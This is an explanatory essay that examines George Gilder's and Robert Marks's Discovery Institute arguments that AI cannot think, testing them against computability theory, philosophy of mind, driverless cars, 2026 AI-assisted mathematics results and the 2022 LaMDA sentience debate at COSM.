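# George Gilder, the Discovery Institute and the case that AI cannot think

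## Gilder, Marks and the organisations that connect them

George Gilder is an American writer on economics and technology who holds that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform work but will never think. In 1990 he co-founded the Discovery Institute, a conservative think tank in Seattle. It is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that a designing mind best explains features of life. The scientific community rejects this claim. The engineer Robert J. Marks directs the institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence and reaches Gilder's conclusion about AI with more mathematical arguments. The two men have made their case in books, on the Mind Matters website and podcast, and at COSM, a yearly technology summit that draws well-known investors and engineers.

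### Two careers

After Harvard, Gilder (born 1939) wrote speeches for Nelson Rockefeller, George Romney and Richard Nixon. He became famous with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defence of supply-side economics, which favours lower taxes as a way to raise output. The book sold over a million copies. He then turned to technology, writing *Microcosm* (1989) on the microchip, *Telecosm* (2000) on fibre optics and *Life After Google* (2018), in which he predicted that blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly, would weaken the big internet companies' control of data.

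Gilder's record as a forecaster is mixed. In *Life After Television* (1990) he predicted that computers linked by fibre-optic cable would make broadcast television obsolete, which was a good call for its time. The subtitle of *The Silicon Eye* (2005) was about making all current computers, cameras and phones obsolete, but the image sensor the book celebrated did not do that. He has been consistent about AI. In a Hoover Institution interview about *Life After Google*, he was already saying that machines cannot take over even in principle. *Gaming AI* (2020), a book of some fifty pages subtitled *Why AI Can't Think but Can Transform Jobs*, gives his reasons.

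Marks is Distinguished Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Baylor University in Texas, according to Mind Matters' *About* page. He specialises in computational intelligence, the branch of engineering that includes neural networks and evolutionary search. Before Baylor he taught at the University of Washington, and he wrote a textbook on neural networks, *Neural Smithing* (1999), with Russell Reed.

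### Who runs and pays for what

Gilder founded the Discovery Institute with Bruce Chapman, his college roommate, as a Seattle branch of the Hudson Institute, another conservative think tank. It became independent a year later.

| Body | What it is | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery Institute | Non-profit think tank | Steven Buri, president; Bruce Chapman, board chair |
| Walter Bradley Center | The institute's programme on human and machine intelligence, since 2018 | Robert J. Marks, director |
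| Mind Matters | The Bradley Center's website and podcast | Denyse O'Leary edits the site; Marks hosts the podcast |
| Discovery Institute Press | The institute's publishing arm | The institute |
| COSM | Yearly technology summit | The institute, with Cole Smead as conference chair in 2025 |

The institute took in $11.8 million in 2024 and spent $13.2 million, according to tax filings published online by the news organisation ProPublica. Those sums cover all its work, including its work on evolution, schooling and homelessness. Grantable's *Discovery Institute* profile, which draws on tax filings, lists $23.9 million in grants from 71 funders between 2020 and 2025. DonorsTrust gave the most, $10.1 million, followed by the National Christian Charitable Foundation with $4.2 million. Both manage giving for other people, whom the filings need not name, so the original donors are mostly unknown.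 Mind Matters also asks readers to donate to the Bradley Center.

Gilder originated the COSM summit and is its main attraction, speaking and interviewing guests throughout, but "chair" is not his standing title. Discovery Institute's *Peter Thiel, Steve Forbes to Headline COSM Technology Summit* (2019), a press release, describes him as "convening" the event along with the institute, the "conference host". A notice on COSM's own site, apparently from the same year, has the institute convening the summit and Gilder chairing it. A release from Discovery Institute (2025) names Smead, who runs the investment firm Smead Capital Management, as "Conference Chair" and credits Gilder with having conceived the summit. The COSM home page for 2026 describes the summit as "designed by" Gilder, and COSM's *2026 Agenda* lists him only as co-founder and senior fellow of the institute. In his own report on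 the 2019 event for COSM, he called it "my COSM conference".

The same few people appear throughout. On the 2026 agenda, Buri opens the summit and Chapman introduces a session. Everyone on a panel named after Marks's book, including the moderator, has a post at the Discovery Institute. Gilder directs its Technology and Democracy Project, according to the biography beneath a COSM invitation by Gilder (2022). Discovery Institute Press published both *Gaming AI* and Marks's *Non-Computable You* (2022). Because the books, podcast and summit all come from one organisation, someone who encounters the argument in all three may mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

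### Why a think tank devoted to intelligent design took up AI

The Bradley Center opened on July 11, 2018, with an evening event in Seattle. The invitation, Mind Matters' *Will the Machines Take Over?* (2018), began with Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and leading theorist of intelligent design, could not attend, so Marks read out his speech. In *How Humans Can Thrive in a World of Increasing Automation*, Dembski gave the Center the task of clarifying the limits of machine intelligence, studying intelligence in nature and, above all, finding ways for people to thrive amid automation. He asked for work on education and on the strain that social media puts on people, and he warned that a centre that only argued with Ray Kurzweil would fall short of its promise.

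The Center is named after Walter Bradley, an engineer at Texas A&M and then Baylor, who led the writing of *The Mystery of Life's Origin*, a 1980s book on the obstacles to life arising from random chemistry. Mind Matters says his struggle over that research inspired the Center.

The two causes share an opposition to materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. If materialism is true, evolution could have produced minds without help, and engineers might one day build one. Both ideas become doubtful if mind is something more than matter. The institute's supporters also hold to human exceptionalism, the view that humans differ from animals and machines in kind and not only in degree. Gilder is open about the religious side of this. In Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* (2020), he called the hope of machine minds "the materialist superstition" and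 described humans as "created in the image of their Creator to be creative and conscious". COSM's *About* page for 2026 uses the same phrase.

The case for intelligent design and the case that AI cannot think also share a technical argument. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no search method beats any other, including blind guessing, when averaged over every possible problem. Dembski and Marks used this theorem to develop an idea they call conservation of information, which holds that a search does better than chance only because somebody supplied knowledge of the problem. On this view, evolution needed a designer's input, and a program's cleverness comes from its programmer.

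In his speech, Dembski used both results to argue that no algorithm (a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow) can be a universal problem solver, whereas human intelligence is general. This does not follow, because the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, nearly all of which have no pattern to find. It therefore has little bearing on a program that learns the regularities of one fairly orderly world. The theorem also applies to any search strategy, including a person's, so it cannot show that people differ from machines. Dembski added that AI researchers had made "zero headway" towards a program that could switch from one kind of problem to another. That was a fair criticism in 2018, but a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and translates poetry.

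This explains the institute's interest in AI but does not settle whether Gilder is right. People with no stake in intelligent design have held similar views. John Searle, an American philosopher who thought consciousness was a biological product of the brain, argued in 1980 that a program does not understand symbols merely by manipulating them.

### The argument of *Gaming AI*

Gilder's argument starts with games. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, and many people took the win as a sign that machines were learning to think. Gilder replies that Go is a special case, because a stone on the board stands only for itself. "The stones are at once symbols and objects," he writes, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Are Computers That Win at Chess Smarter Than Geniuses?* (2020) reprints. He argues that a computer that runs through positions very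 fast will win, because whatever is true of its symbols is also true of the game.

In Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020), Gilder told Marks that mathematics and computer code are labels that human minds have to apply to reality. He takes the idea from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who held that signs involve three things: the sign, its object and an "interpretant". Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven't Created True Thinking Machines* gives the example of a carton of eggs, in which the eggs are the object, "12" is the symbol, and the person who connects them is the interpretant. Gilder argues that if AI's builders leave out the interpreter, bias and hidden assumptions fill the gap between symbol and object. In his view, a machine trained on slightly wrong measurements of the past then multiplies the errors, whereas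 many separate human minds check one another.

Gilder also argues that believers in the Singularity, Kurzweil's name for a future point at which machine intelligence transforms human life and merges with it, must make six assumptions about the world. Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn't Follow Our Rules* (2020) discusses one of them, that "the same inputs always produce the same outputs". Gilder thinks this is true of Go but not of life. In his report on COSM 2019, he granted that computers "can explore any deterministic regime at gigahertz speeds", but objected that neither the universe nor the human mind is deterministic. He concludes that programs need human "oracles" to write and interpret them, a point he credits to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science.

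*Gaming AI* adopts Marks's view that human creativity is "non-algorithmic". Marks supports this view with Turing's proof that some tasks are non-computable, meaning that no algorithm can carry them out in every case. Gilder combines it with Claude Shannon's theory of information, in which a message is informative to the extent that it is surprising. The review *Gilder, George*, from Investing by the Books, summarises his argument as being that a deterministic machine produces no surprises and so creates nothing. Gilder and Marks agreed on the podcast that this rules out superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Marks said that such an AI would have to write software better than itself, and that this takes creativity.

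### Peirce, Turing and the human interpreter

Peirce's theory gives little support to the second step. In it, the interpretant is the effect that a sign produces, typically a further thought or sign, and not the person who reads the sign. In a 1908 letter to Victoria Welby, he defined it as an effect "upon a person", but he called those words a "sop to Cerberus", a concession he made because he despaired of making his broader idea understood. In 1906 he had written that thought appears in the work of bees and even in crystals. Scholars disagree about how far he meant to take this. Still, the definition does not require a conscious human, and the egg example substitutes the interpreter for the interpretant. Gilder would have found better support in "Logical Machines", a short 1887 paper in which Peirce denied that machines have any originality or initiative.

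The appeal to Turing is even weaker. In a 1939 paper, Turing imagined an ordinary computing machine with access to an "oracle", an unexplained source of answers to a problem that no algorithm solves. He said that the oracle could not be a machine, and he showed that some problems would remain unsolvable even with its help. The oracle was a way to compare unsolvable problems. Turing did not say that working programs need oracles, or that people are oracles.

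These corrections leave open how the symbols inside a computer come to be about anything. Philosophers have no agreed answer, and Gilder is entitled to doubt that a program means what it prints. But he concludes that because a machine does not understand a task, it cannot do it, and that does not follow. Searle recognised this. In his thought experiment, the person shuffling symbols answers questions in Chinese perfectly well without understanding any of them.

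The claim about what machines can do has to be judged on evidence, and some of the evidence against it comes from Gilder's own side. Mind Matters lists poker among the games that AI has conquered, although the cards are dealt at random and players cannot see one another's hands. Gilder reported from COSM 2019 that, out of 40 proteins, DeepMind had raised the number whose shapes could be predicted from two or three to about 33. He classed this as a deterministic regime. But proteins are physical molecules, so the program's symbols stand for something outside the computer, which is where he argues that computers run into trouble. If a field counts as deterministic once a computer has mastered it, no success could count as evidence against his claim.

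AI's failures can also be awkward for Gilder. Mind Matters reported that researchers had built a program to exploit the blind spots of KataGo, a strong Go program, and had beaten it in 50 to 99 percent of games, depending on how far ahead KataGo looked. This is good evidence that a program can play superbly without a sound grasp of the game. But Gilder cannot explain the losses by a gap between map and territory, because on his account Go has no such gap.

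Shannon's measure of surprise depends on what the receiver already knows. AlphaGo's builders could not predict its moves, so the moves gave them information even if the hardware was deterministic. But dice rolls are also unpredictable and create nothing, which suggests that surprise is the wrong test of creativity.

Gilder told Marks that one human brain has about as many connections as the whole internet and runs on 12 to 14 watts, while the internet needs gigawatts. This comparison is relevant to how much energy machine intelligence needs, but it doesn't settle what machines can do. Gilder also recalls that biologists spent ten years mapping the 7,000 connections between a roundworm's 300 neurons and still could not explain how its brain works. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could copy a mind from its wiring diagram, but engineers do not build current AI systems that way.

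### Driverless cars as a test

Driving on public roads tests the argument better than any board game does. In 2020, Mind Matters applied the argument to self-driving cars. It distinguished cars that could drive anywhere, which it considered a mistaken goal, from cars that stay within a fully mapped area, like those of Google's sister company Waymo. It said the second kind was making progress because a car with a reliable map does not need to think like a human.

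Those gains have been large. Waymo sells driverless rides in several American cities, and in its published safety analyses its cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The map cannot account for all of that, because it includes lanes and kerbs but not a cyclist who swerves or a van that stops without warning. The car has to identify those from its sensors and act at once, with nobody in the driver's seat to apply the labels. It could not do this if symbols referred to real things only through a human mind at the moment of use.

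A weaker version of Gilder's claim is easier to defend. People drew the maps, designed the training and decided where the cars may go, and some of the worst failures come where the road differs from what those people prepared for. Waymo's cars have had trouble in construction zones and at emergency scenes. The company has also recalled its software repeatedly since 2024, including in June 2024 after a car struck a utility pole in Phoenix. When a road crew closes a lane after the map was drawn, the map no longer matches the territory. Such failures support caution about where to send the cars, but they show a reliability problem that engineers can measure and reduce, which is much less than the barrier in principle that Gilder set out to prove.

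## Marks's argument in Non-Computable You

Gilder argues that symbols need a human interpreter. Marks tries to reach the same conclusion from the mathematics of computation. Marks (2022), in *Why You Are Not — and Cannot Be — Computable*, an excerpt from the first chapter of his book, asks whether AI will ever replace attorneys, physicians, military strategists and design engineers. He answers no, and his argument comes down to this:

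1. Computers run only algorithms.
2. Some tasks are non-computable.
3. Human creativity, understanding and sentience (the capacity to feel) are non-computable.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have them.

The first two steps are sound. In *Cannot Compute*, a 2023 essay in Salvo magazine, Marks extends them to all future computers through the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis holds that the simple abstract machine Turing described in 1936 can carry out any step-by-step procedure if it has enough time and memory, so faster chips do not make more tasks computable.

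But Marks also writes that computers "only do what they're programmed by humans to do", which is a different claim. Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, and that procedure then sets billions of numbers in the network. The trained network is still an algorithm, but no one wrote it, and no one understands it in detail.

### What the halting problem rules out

Marks's standard example of a non-computable task is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing's proof, in modern terms, starts by assuming that some program H always gives the right answer. H can then be used to build a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H's answer is "stops" and stopping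 if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so no program can solve the halting problem.

Goldbach's conjecture illustrates what this does and doesn't rule out. It dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It appears to be still open, as nobody seems to have announced a proof or a counterexample by early December 2026. A short program can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try every pair of smaller primes, and stop at the first even number that fails, so it stops only if the conjecture is false. H would settle the matter at once, but a machine without H might still settle it by finding a proof or reaching a counterexample.

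Something like this has already happened with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes. Mathematicians had long known how to write a program that would stop only if the hypothesis was false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's Claude, so that program will run forever. A computer therefore helped answer one instance of the question of whether a program will stop, which Marks uses to show the limits of computers.

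Turing's theorem rules out a single method for deciding whether a program stops that works for every program. Nobody has shown that people have such a method. If they did, they could tell whether the Goldbach program stops. Mathematicians and programs both settle some cases with techniques that fail on others. The same goes for Marks's other examples in the Salvo essay, such as finding how far an arbitrary file can be compressed, which neither an algorithm nor a person can do for every file.

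The theorem is also hard to apply to the professions, because a non-computable task is always an infinite family of questions. For any finite list of questions, some program prints the right answers, even if nobody knows which program it is. An attorney writes a finite number of briefs, so the halting problem cannot make any of them impossible for a machine to write. Marks himself writes that all mathematical proofs are algorithmic. A program that generated every possible string of symbols and checked each one would eventually find a formal proof of any provable theorem. It would be hopelessly slow, but computability doesn't depend on speed. Marks would need a separate argument that machines cannot find good proofs or briefs in a reasonable time, and he doesn't give one.

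### Creativity and the Lovelace test

Marks's argument therefore depends on the claim that human creativity and understanding are non-algorithmic. In a 2019 talk quoted in Mind Matters News' *Computer Prof* (2022), he described the halting problem and then asked whether people do anything that nobody can write code for. "And the answer, I would say, is yes," he said, naming creativity as the most testable case. In another excerpt from the book, Marks writes that Turing developed computer science that "shows humans are non-computable". But Turing's theorem is about programs and doesn't show this about humans. The computer scientist William Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that no argument for the non-computability of any part of cognition has gained the general acceptance that the halting problem has. That doesn't show that cognition is computable, but it does mean that Marks's claim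 about humans is less certain than Turing's theorem.

Marks sometimes makes the claim that computers cannot be creative true by definition. Discussing creativity with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, he said that once somebody reduces a concept to a formula a computer can use, it is no longer creative. This would hold whatever a computer produced, so it can't be used to predict what computers can produce.

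His main evidence is the Lovelace test. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned her remark into a test that a program passes if it meets three conditions:

- The program produces some output.
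- The output comes from a process that the program can repeat, and not from a hardware fluke.
- The program's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the program produced it.

*Machines with Minds?* (Marks, 2022), an excerpt from the book's second chapter, gives this definition in an endnote and a shorter version in the text. But Marks judges actual programs by whether they did something beyond their programmers' intent. AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that its builders had not expected, but Marks says it fails this test because it was still playing Go, as they had trained it to do. He says it would have passed if it had beaten all comers at Parcheesi or trash-talked Sedol.

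Marks also describes work that he and Ben Thompson of Penn State did for the US Office of Naval Research. They used an evolutionary search to find rules that would keep a simulated swarm of prey, called "dweebs", alive as long as possible among predators called "bullies". In the resulting solution, one dweeb led all the bullies in circles while the rest huddled in a corner, and when it died another took over. Nothing in the code called for sacrifice, and the result surprised both men. Marks still says the program failed the test, because they had told it to search for long survival. He says it would have passed if the dweebs had started killing bullies, but that this will never happen because the code does not allow it.

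By that standard no program can pass, because a program can only do what its code allows. The verdict also depends on how broadly one describes the programmers' intent. AlphaGo's famous move was within its builders' intent if they meant it to play Go, but not if they meant it to play as strong humans do. Marks's version of the test gets harder as a machine can do more kinds of things, because the intent behind a general-purpose model is so broad that almost nothing falls outside it. Mind Matters applied this reasoning to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, arguing that its interesting responses did not count because its builders meant it to generate them.

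Marks's complaint that AlphaGo could do only one thing has a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Descartes, who thought that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason works in every situation. The complaint applies to AlphaGo but not to current language models, which can discuss Parcheesi tactics and trash-talk an opponent without anyone having written code for either.

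Turing answered Lovelace in 1950 by saying that machines often took him by surprise. Marks replies that this happened only because Turing had made errors or forgotten what he had done. Turing's better answer was about learning. He asked who could be sure that a person's original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little of what went on inside it. Engineers who train neural networks today are in that position, which is close to what the 2001 definition requires.

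### Understanding and felt experience

Marks relies on Searle's Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters by their shapes. A computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so if he doesn't understand Chinese by following them, neither does the computer.

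Marks's version of the Chinese room, in Mind Matters News' *Get a Sneak Peek of the New Non-Computable You Audiobook*, replaces the rulebook with filing cabinets full of questions and their answers. He calls IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, a "humongous Chinese room". The filing cabinets make the machine easier to dismiss, but they could not store enough answers for a conversation. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there would still be too many meaningful ones to store, so a program that answers new questions has to work the answers out.

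The usual objection to Searle is that he is only one part of the room, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do everything in his head and still understand no Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for over forty years. But Searle's argument assumes that the room gives perfect answers, so it doesn't support the idea that tasks requiring understanding are non-computable.

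In his argument from felt experience, Marks says that nobody can convey the taste of a lemon to a man born without taste or smell, and concludes that nobody can write an algorithm for that taste. He says the same of the pain he felt when a doctor set his broken wrist. But a complete description of Marks's own brain would not convey the taste to that man either, even though Marks can taste lemons. So a description's failure to convey a feeling does not show that the thing described feels nothing. Turing's results do not apply here either, because they concern tasks with right and wrong outputs, and a pain is not an output.

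Marks may still be right that computers feel nothing. No performance can settle this, because a machine could write a moving letter of condolence with or without feeling anything. In a commentary on Turing's 1950 paper, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad separates doing, which anyone can observe, from thinking, which is an internal state. Marks's list of non-computable traits mixes the two. Grief and pain are feelings, but creativity depends partly on what someone produces, and replacing an attorney or a design engineer depends almost entirely on it. Evidence can therefore count against his claims about what computers can do.

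### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Marks also appeals to the physicist Roger Penrose, who does have an argument that human thought is non-computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published a version of it in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a sequel. The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can list, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which in effect states that the system does not prove G. The system would be inconsistent if it proved G, so it does not prove G. That is what G states, so G is true. Lucas and Penrose then suppose that some machine can prove everything a mathematician can. The mathematician can see that the machine's G is true, but the machine cannot prove it. They conclude that no such machine exists.

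Most logicians reject this. Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that the mathematician knows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To know that G itself is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent, and nobody could check this for a system as complicated as a human mind. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, was confident in his own axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Before Putnam, Turing had pointed out that people make mistakes too, and that Gödel's theorem does not limit a machine that is allowed to make them. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are.

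Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. He thought that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human can ever solve. He hoped the first was true but did not think his theorem proved it.

Penrose is also an awkward ally for an institute that opposes materialism, because he thinks the mind is physical and looks for its non-computable part in the quantum physics of the brain. If he is right, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same physics.

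### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the claims about what AI can do, because proofs can be checked. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and said it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics.

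Marks responded within days in Mind Matters News' *What AI Has and Hasn’t Solved Recently in Math* (2026). He called the work "jaw-dropping" but classed it as horizontal innovation, which combines existing ideas. He says vertical innovation, such as calculus, relativity, game theory and information theory, takes raw creativity. He promised to concede that AI can do this once it has the equivalent of "a true flash of genius". He also disputed OpenAI's claim that its result was a first, since AI tools had already solved other Erdős problems. But the remarks he quotes from the mathematician Terence Tao are about the easiest open problems and some whose solutions had already been published, so they don't contradict OpenAI's claim about a prominent one.

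The engineer Georgios Mappouras thought that even this gave AI too much credit. In *Horizontal Innovation Requires More Than Novel Outputs*, published by Mind Matters News in June 2026, he argued that AI produces new outputs but had not invented "fundamentally new algorithms", such as the fast Fourier transform or public-key cryptography.

In October an AI system invented an algorithm for 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* true-or-false variables can be assigned values that meet every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of three named variables to have a stated value. Trying every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but all of them still took exponential time in the worst case, and according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no method could avoid this. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains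 the hypothesis for general readers.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found its core on October 16 without human input, producing 14 million tokens (word fragments). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also has a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI announced a similar result at the same time.

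The new methods may have no practical use. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. That makes the algorithm less useful but no less original. Mappouras's claim seems hard to defend unless an algorithm that a machine invents counts as just another output. In that case, the fast Fourier transform was just another output of human brains, which no human designed either.

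Claude probably passed the Lovelace test as defined in 2001. The algorithm was not a hardware fluke, and OpenAI's similar result makes luck an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's staff can explain much of the algorithm, but the test depends on whether they can explain how the model produced it. They know how they trained the model and can read what it wrote while working, but nobody can yet trace in detail why a network of that size produces one idea and not another. If a general account of the training were enough to explain the algorithm, a general account of neurons and schooling would be enough to explain every human discovery.

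The model fails Marks's test as he words it, because Anthropic built it to solve hard problems and it solved one. A student who solves a problem that defeated the teacher would fail for the same reason. Even a machine that produces something other than what it was asked for might not satisfy Marks. In another case Anthropic describes, a staff member who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. On a second attempt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, a lesser result than the proof requested. Marks could still say that Claude's builders meant it to do mathematics.

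Marks does not appear to have commented on the results of October and November. His best reply would be that the 3-SAT algorithm is horizontal too. The paper's 92 references range from logic to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, so the algorithm may well be a fusion of existing ideas. By contrast, the reporter of Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* writes that GPT-5.4 Pro, given a single prompt, seems to have used a method that was totally new for that kind of problem. Still, Marks can fairly point out that AI does not appear to have founded a field as important as calculus or information theory.

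The Riemann proof is a less clean test because, as Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Alpöge guided the work extensively over several months. Other sceptics point to what machines have not yet done. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, reports that within a week of the news a fellow researcher told him AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people understanding and say the AI proofs have not. It is reasonable to want good questions and understanding from mathematics, but the halting problem does not show that AI cannot supply them, and a future system might.

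Marks's distinction also undermines what he says about the professions. His example of horizontal innovation is Robert Kearns, the engineering professor who invented the intermittent windscreen wiper after thinking about how eyelids blink. Marks says this sort of fusion is enough for a patent. If AI can innovate horizontally, as he grants, it can do the kind of work design engineers do.

In a January 2026 letter offering lectures to an engineering society, Marks still said that AI would not replace attorneys, physicians or computer programmers. He may be partly right, because courts and hospitals want a licensed person to answer for mistakes, and many patients would rather see a human doctor. But these reasons depend on laws and preferences, which legislators and patients can change.

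## What is said about AI at the COSM summits

COSM is where Gilder and Marks put these arguments to people who build and finance technology. Gilder promised 2022 attendees the company of "hundreds of investors, researchers, technologists, and tech executives". The summit runs two or three days, with talks, panels and on-stage interviews. The early in-person rate in 2019 was $950, according to Mediastreet, and COSM's *AI, Blockchain, Crypto, and Life After Google* offered a virtual ticket to 14 of that year's sessions for $499. In 2025 admission included most meals but not the hotel, which had a COSM rate of $234 a night. Gretchen Huizinga, a former host of Microsoft Research's podcast, wrote in AI and Faith's *A brief review of COSM 2021* that the schedule left almost no free time and that she didn't want any, because the talks kept surprising her.

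Little of the COSM programme is about whether machines can think. About seven of the twenty or so sessions on the 2026 agenda are about AI, and only three of those are about minds. The other sessions cover subjects such as chips, Chinese technology, water and vocational education. The themes in 2023 were AI, graphene and China, according to RealClearMarkets' *Energy Realities at the Nexus of Techno-Optimism* (2023). Gilder's long account of the 2019 summit leaves out the panel on which Marks answered Ray Kurzweil.

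Until 2024 COSM met in Bellevue, across the lake from Seattle. In 2025 it moved to Scottsdale, Arizona, a state that the Discovery Institute called an emerging hub of innovation. Chip makers are building large factories near Phoenix, and the programme now has sessions on the state's chip industry and water supply.

The argument about minds is older than COSM. In 1998 Kurzweil faced a group of critics at Telecosm, a conference Gilder used to run with Forbes. The institute turned the exchange into a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), edited by Jay Richards, a philosopher and senior fellow who is still a regular at COSM. Kurzweil wrote the opening chapter. John Searle, William Dembski, the biologist Michael Denton and the ecologist Thomas Ray criticised his views, and Kurzweil replied at length.

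### Kurzweil and his critics in 2019

Mind Matters' *Venture Capital Manager at COSM 2021 to Listen and Learn* (2021) recalls that Kurzweil spoke to the first COSM by video and predicted that people would merge with their computers by 2045. A panel of his critics, sponsored by the Bradley Center, then responded without him. Its members were Marks, Harvey Mudd College computer scientist George Montañez, and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Matt McIlwain of the Seattle investment firm Madrona moderated.

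Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* reports Etzioni's warning that "if we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong" and his claim that computers retrieve words without understanding them. He thought most people would see something wrong with a press release announcing an "artificial scientist". That example is less convincing now that an AI model has found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm by itself. But Etzioni was objecting to hype and timetables, which is compatible with expecting thinking machines eventually.

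Montañez disputed Kurzweil's claim that AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, had needed no instructions. He said that a human still had to define what the program was rewarded for. This is true, but telling a program what counts as winning is very different from telling it how to win. Marks compared the Singularity to the homunculus, the artificial man that alchemists hoped to make, and predicted that history would remember both the same way. In making this comparison, he assumed what he needed to show. Alchemists never produced even part of a homunculus, whereas Kurzweil could point to programs that worked.

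According to COSM, Erik Larson gave a solo talk at the 2021 summit on "Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do". In his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he argues that nobody knows how to program abduction, Peirce's term for guessing the best explanation of incomplete evidence. The agenda lists no respondent, but Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, spoke that evening about how AI might change the world by 2041.

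### The LaMDA debate of 2022

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published a conversation with LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, and said it might be sentient. Google fired him the next month. In November he joined Marks and Montañez at COSM for an hour-long session called "AI: Friend or Foe?", which McIlwain again moderated.

Marks opened by criticising the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. He showed eight faces, four of real people and four generated by a website, and said that only the real ones had a person behind the picture. The faces show that appearances can mislead, but the judge in a Turing test can question the machine about anything, which nobody can do with a photograph.

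Montañez recommended this. He said that "adversarial questions", which a chatbot's makers had not prepared it for, would produce nonsense and expose its lack of understanding. He also made a good point about how a chatbot's character can excuse its mistakes. Lemoine had described LaMDA as a sweet child of seven or eight who happened to know physics. Montañez recalled an earlier chatbot whose makers presented it as an immigrant teenager, so that people would blame its mistakes on poor English or goofing off instead of a lack of understanding.

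Lemoine said he wasn't trying to convince anyone, because people would see for themselves once they used such systems. He compared LaMDA's training data to a person's experiences and its neural network to a brain. But the training data weakened his evidence, because it included a vast amount of human writing, much of it about joy, fear and loneliness. LaMDA would have produced sentences about those feelings whether or not it had any. When it wrote to Lemoine that it enjoyed "spending time with friends and family", it was probably repeating a common human answer.

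Mind Matters' *Experts At COSM Debate Whether Chatbot Was Sentient* (2022) makes the same point about friends and family. It is less convincing when it dismisses LaMDA's remarks about being "a spiritual person". It argues that the chatbot probably picked up this outlook from the media, but many people get their outlook that way too. The article ends by siding with the sceptics, arguing that if feelings and souls are real, a machine "can never really be human". But the panel was debating whether LaMDA was sentient, and an animal such as a dog can be sentient without being human.

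Marks and Lemoine continued the argument on Marks's podcast, in Mind Matters' *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*. Lemoine said he had asked LaMDA about its family, and that it regarded Meena, an earlier Google chatbot, as its mother and AlphaStar, a game-playing program, as its father. This evidence again came only from LaMDA's own statements. He also said that LaMDA joined all of Google's AI systems together, so turning it off would mean powering down Google. Google's 2022 paper on LaMDA describes a much more modest system, a language model with a search tool, a calculator and a translator.

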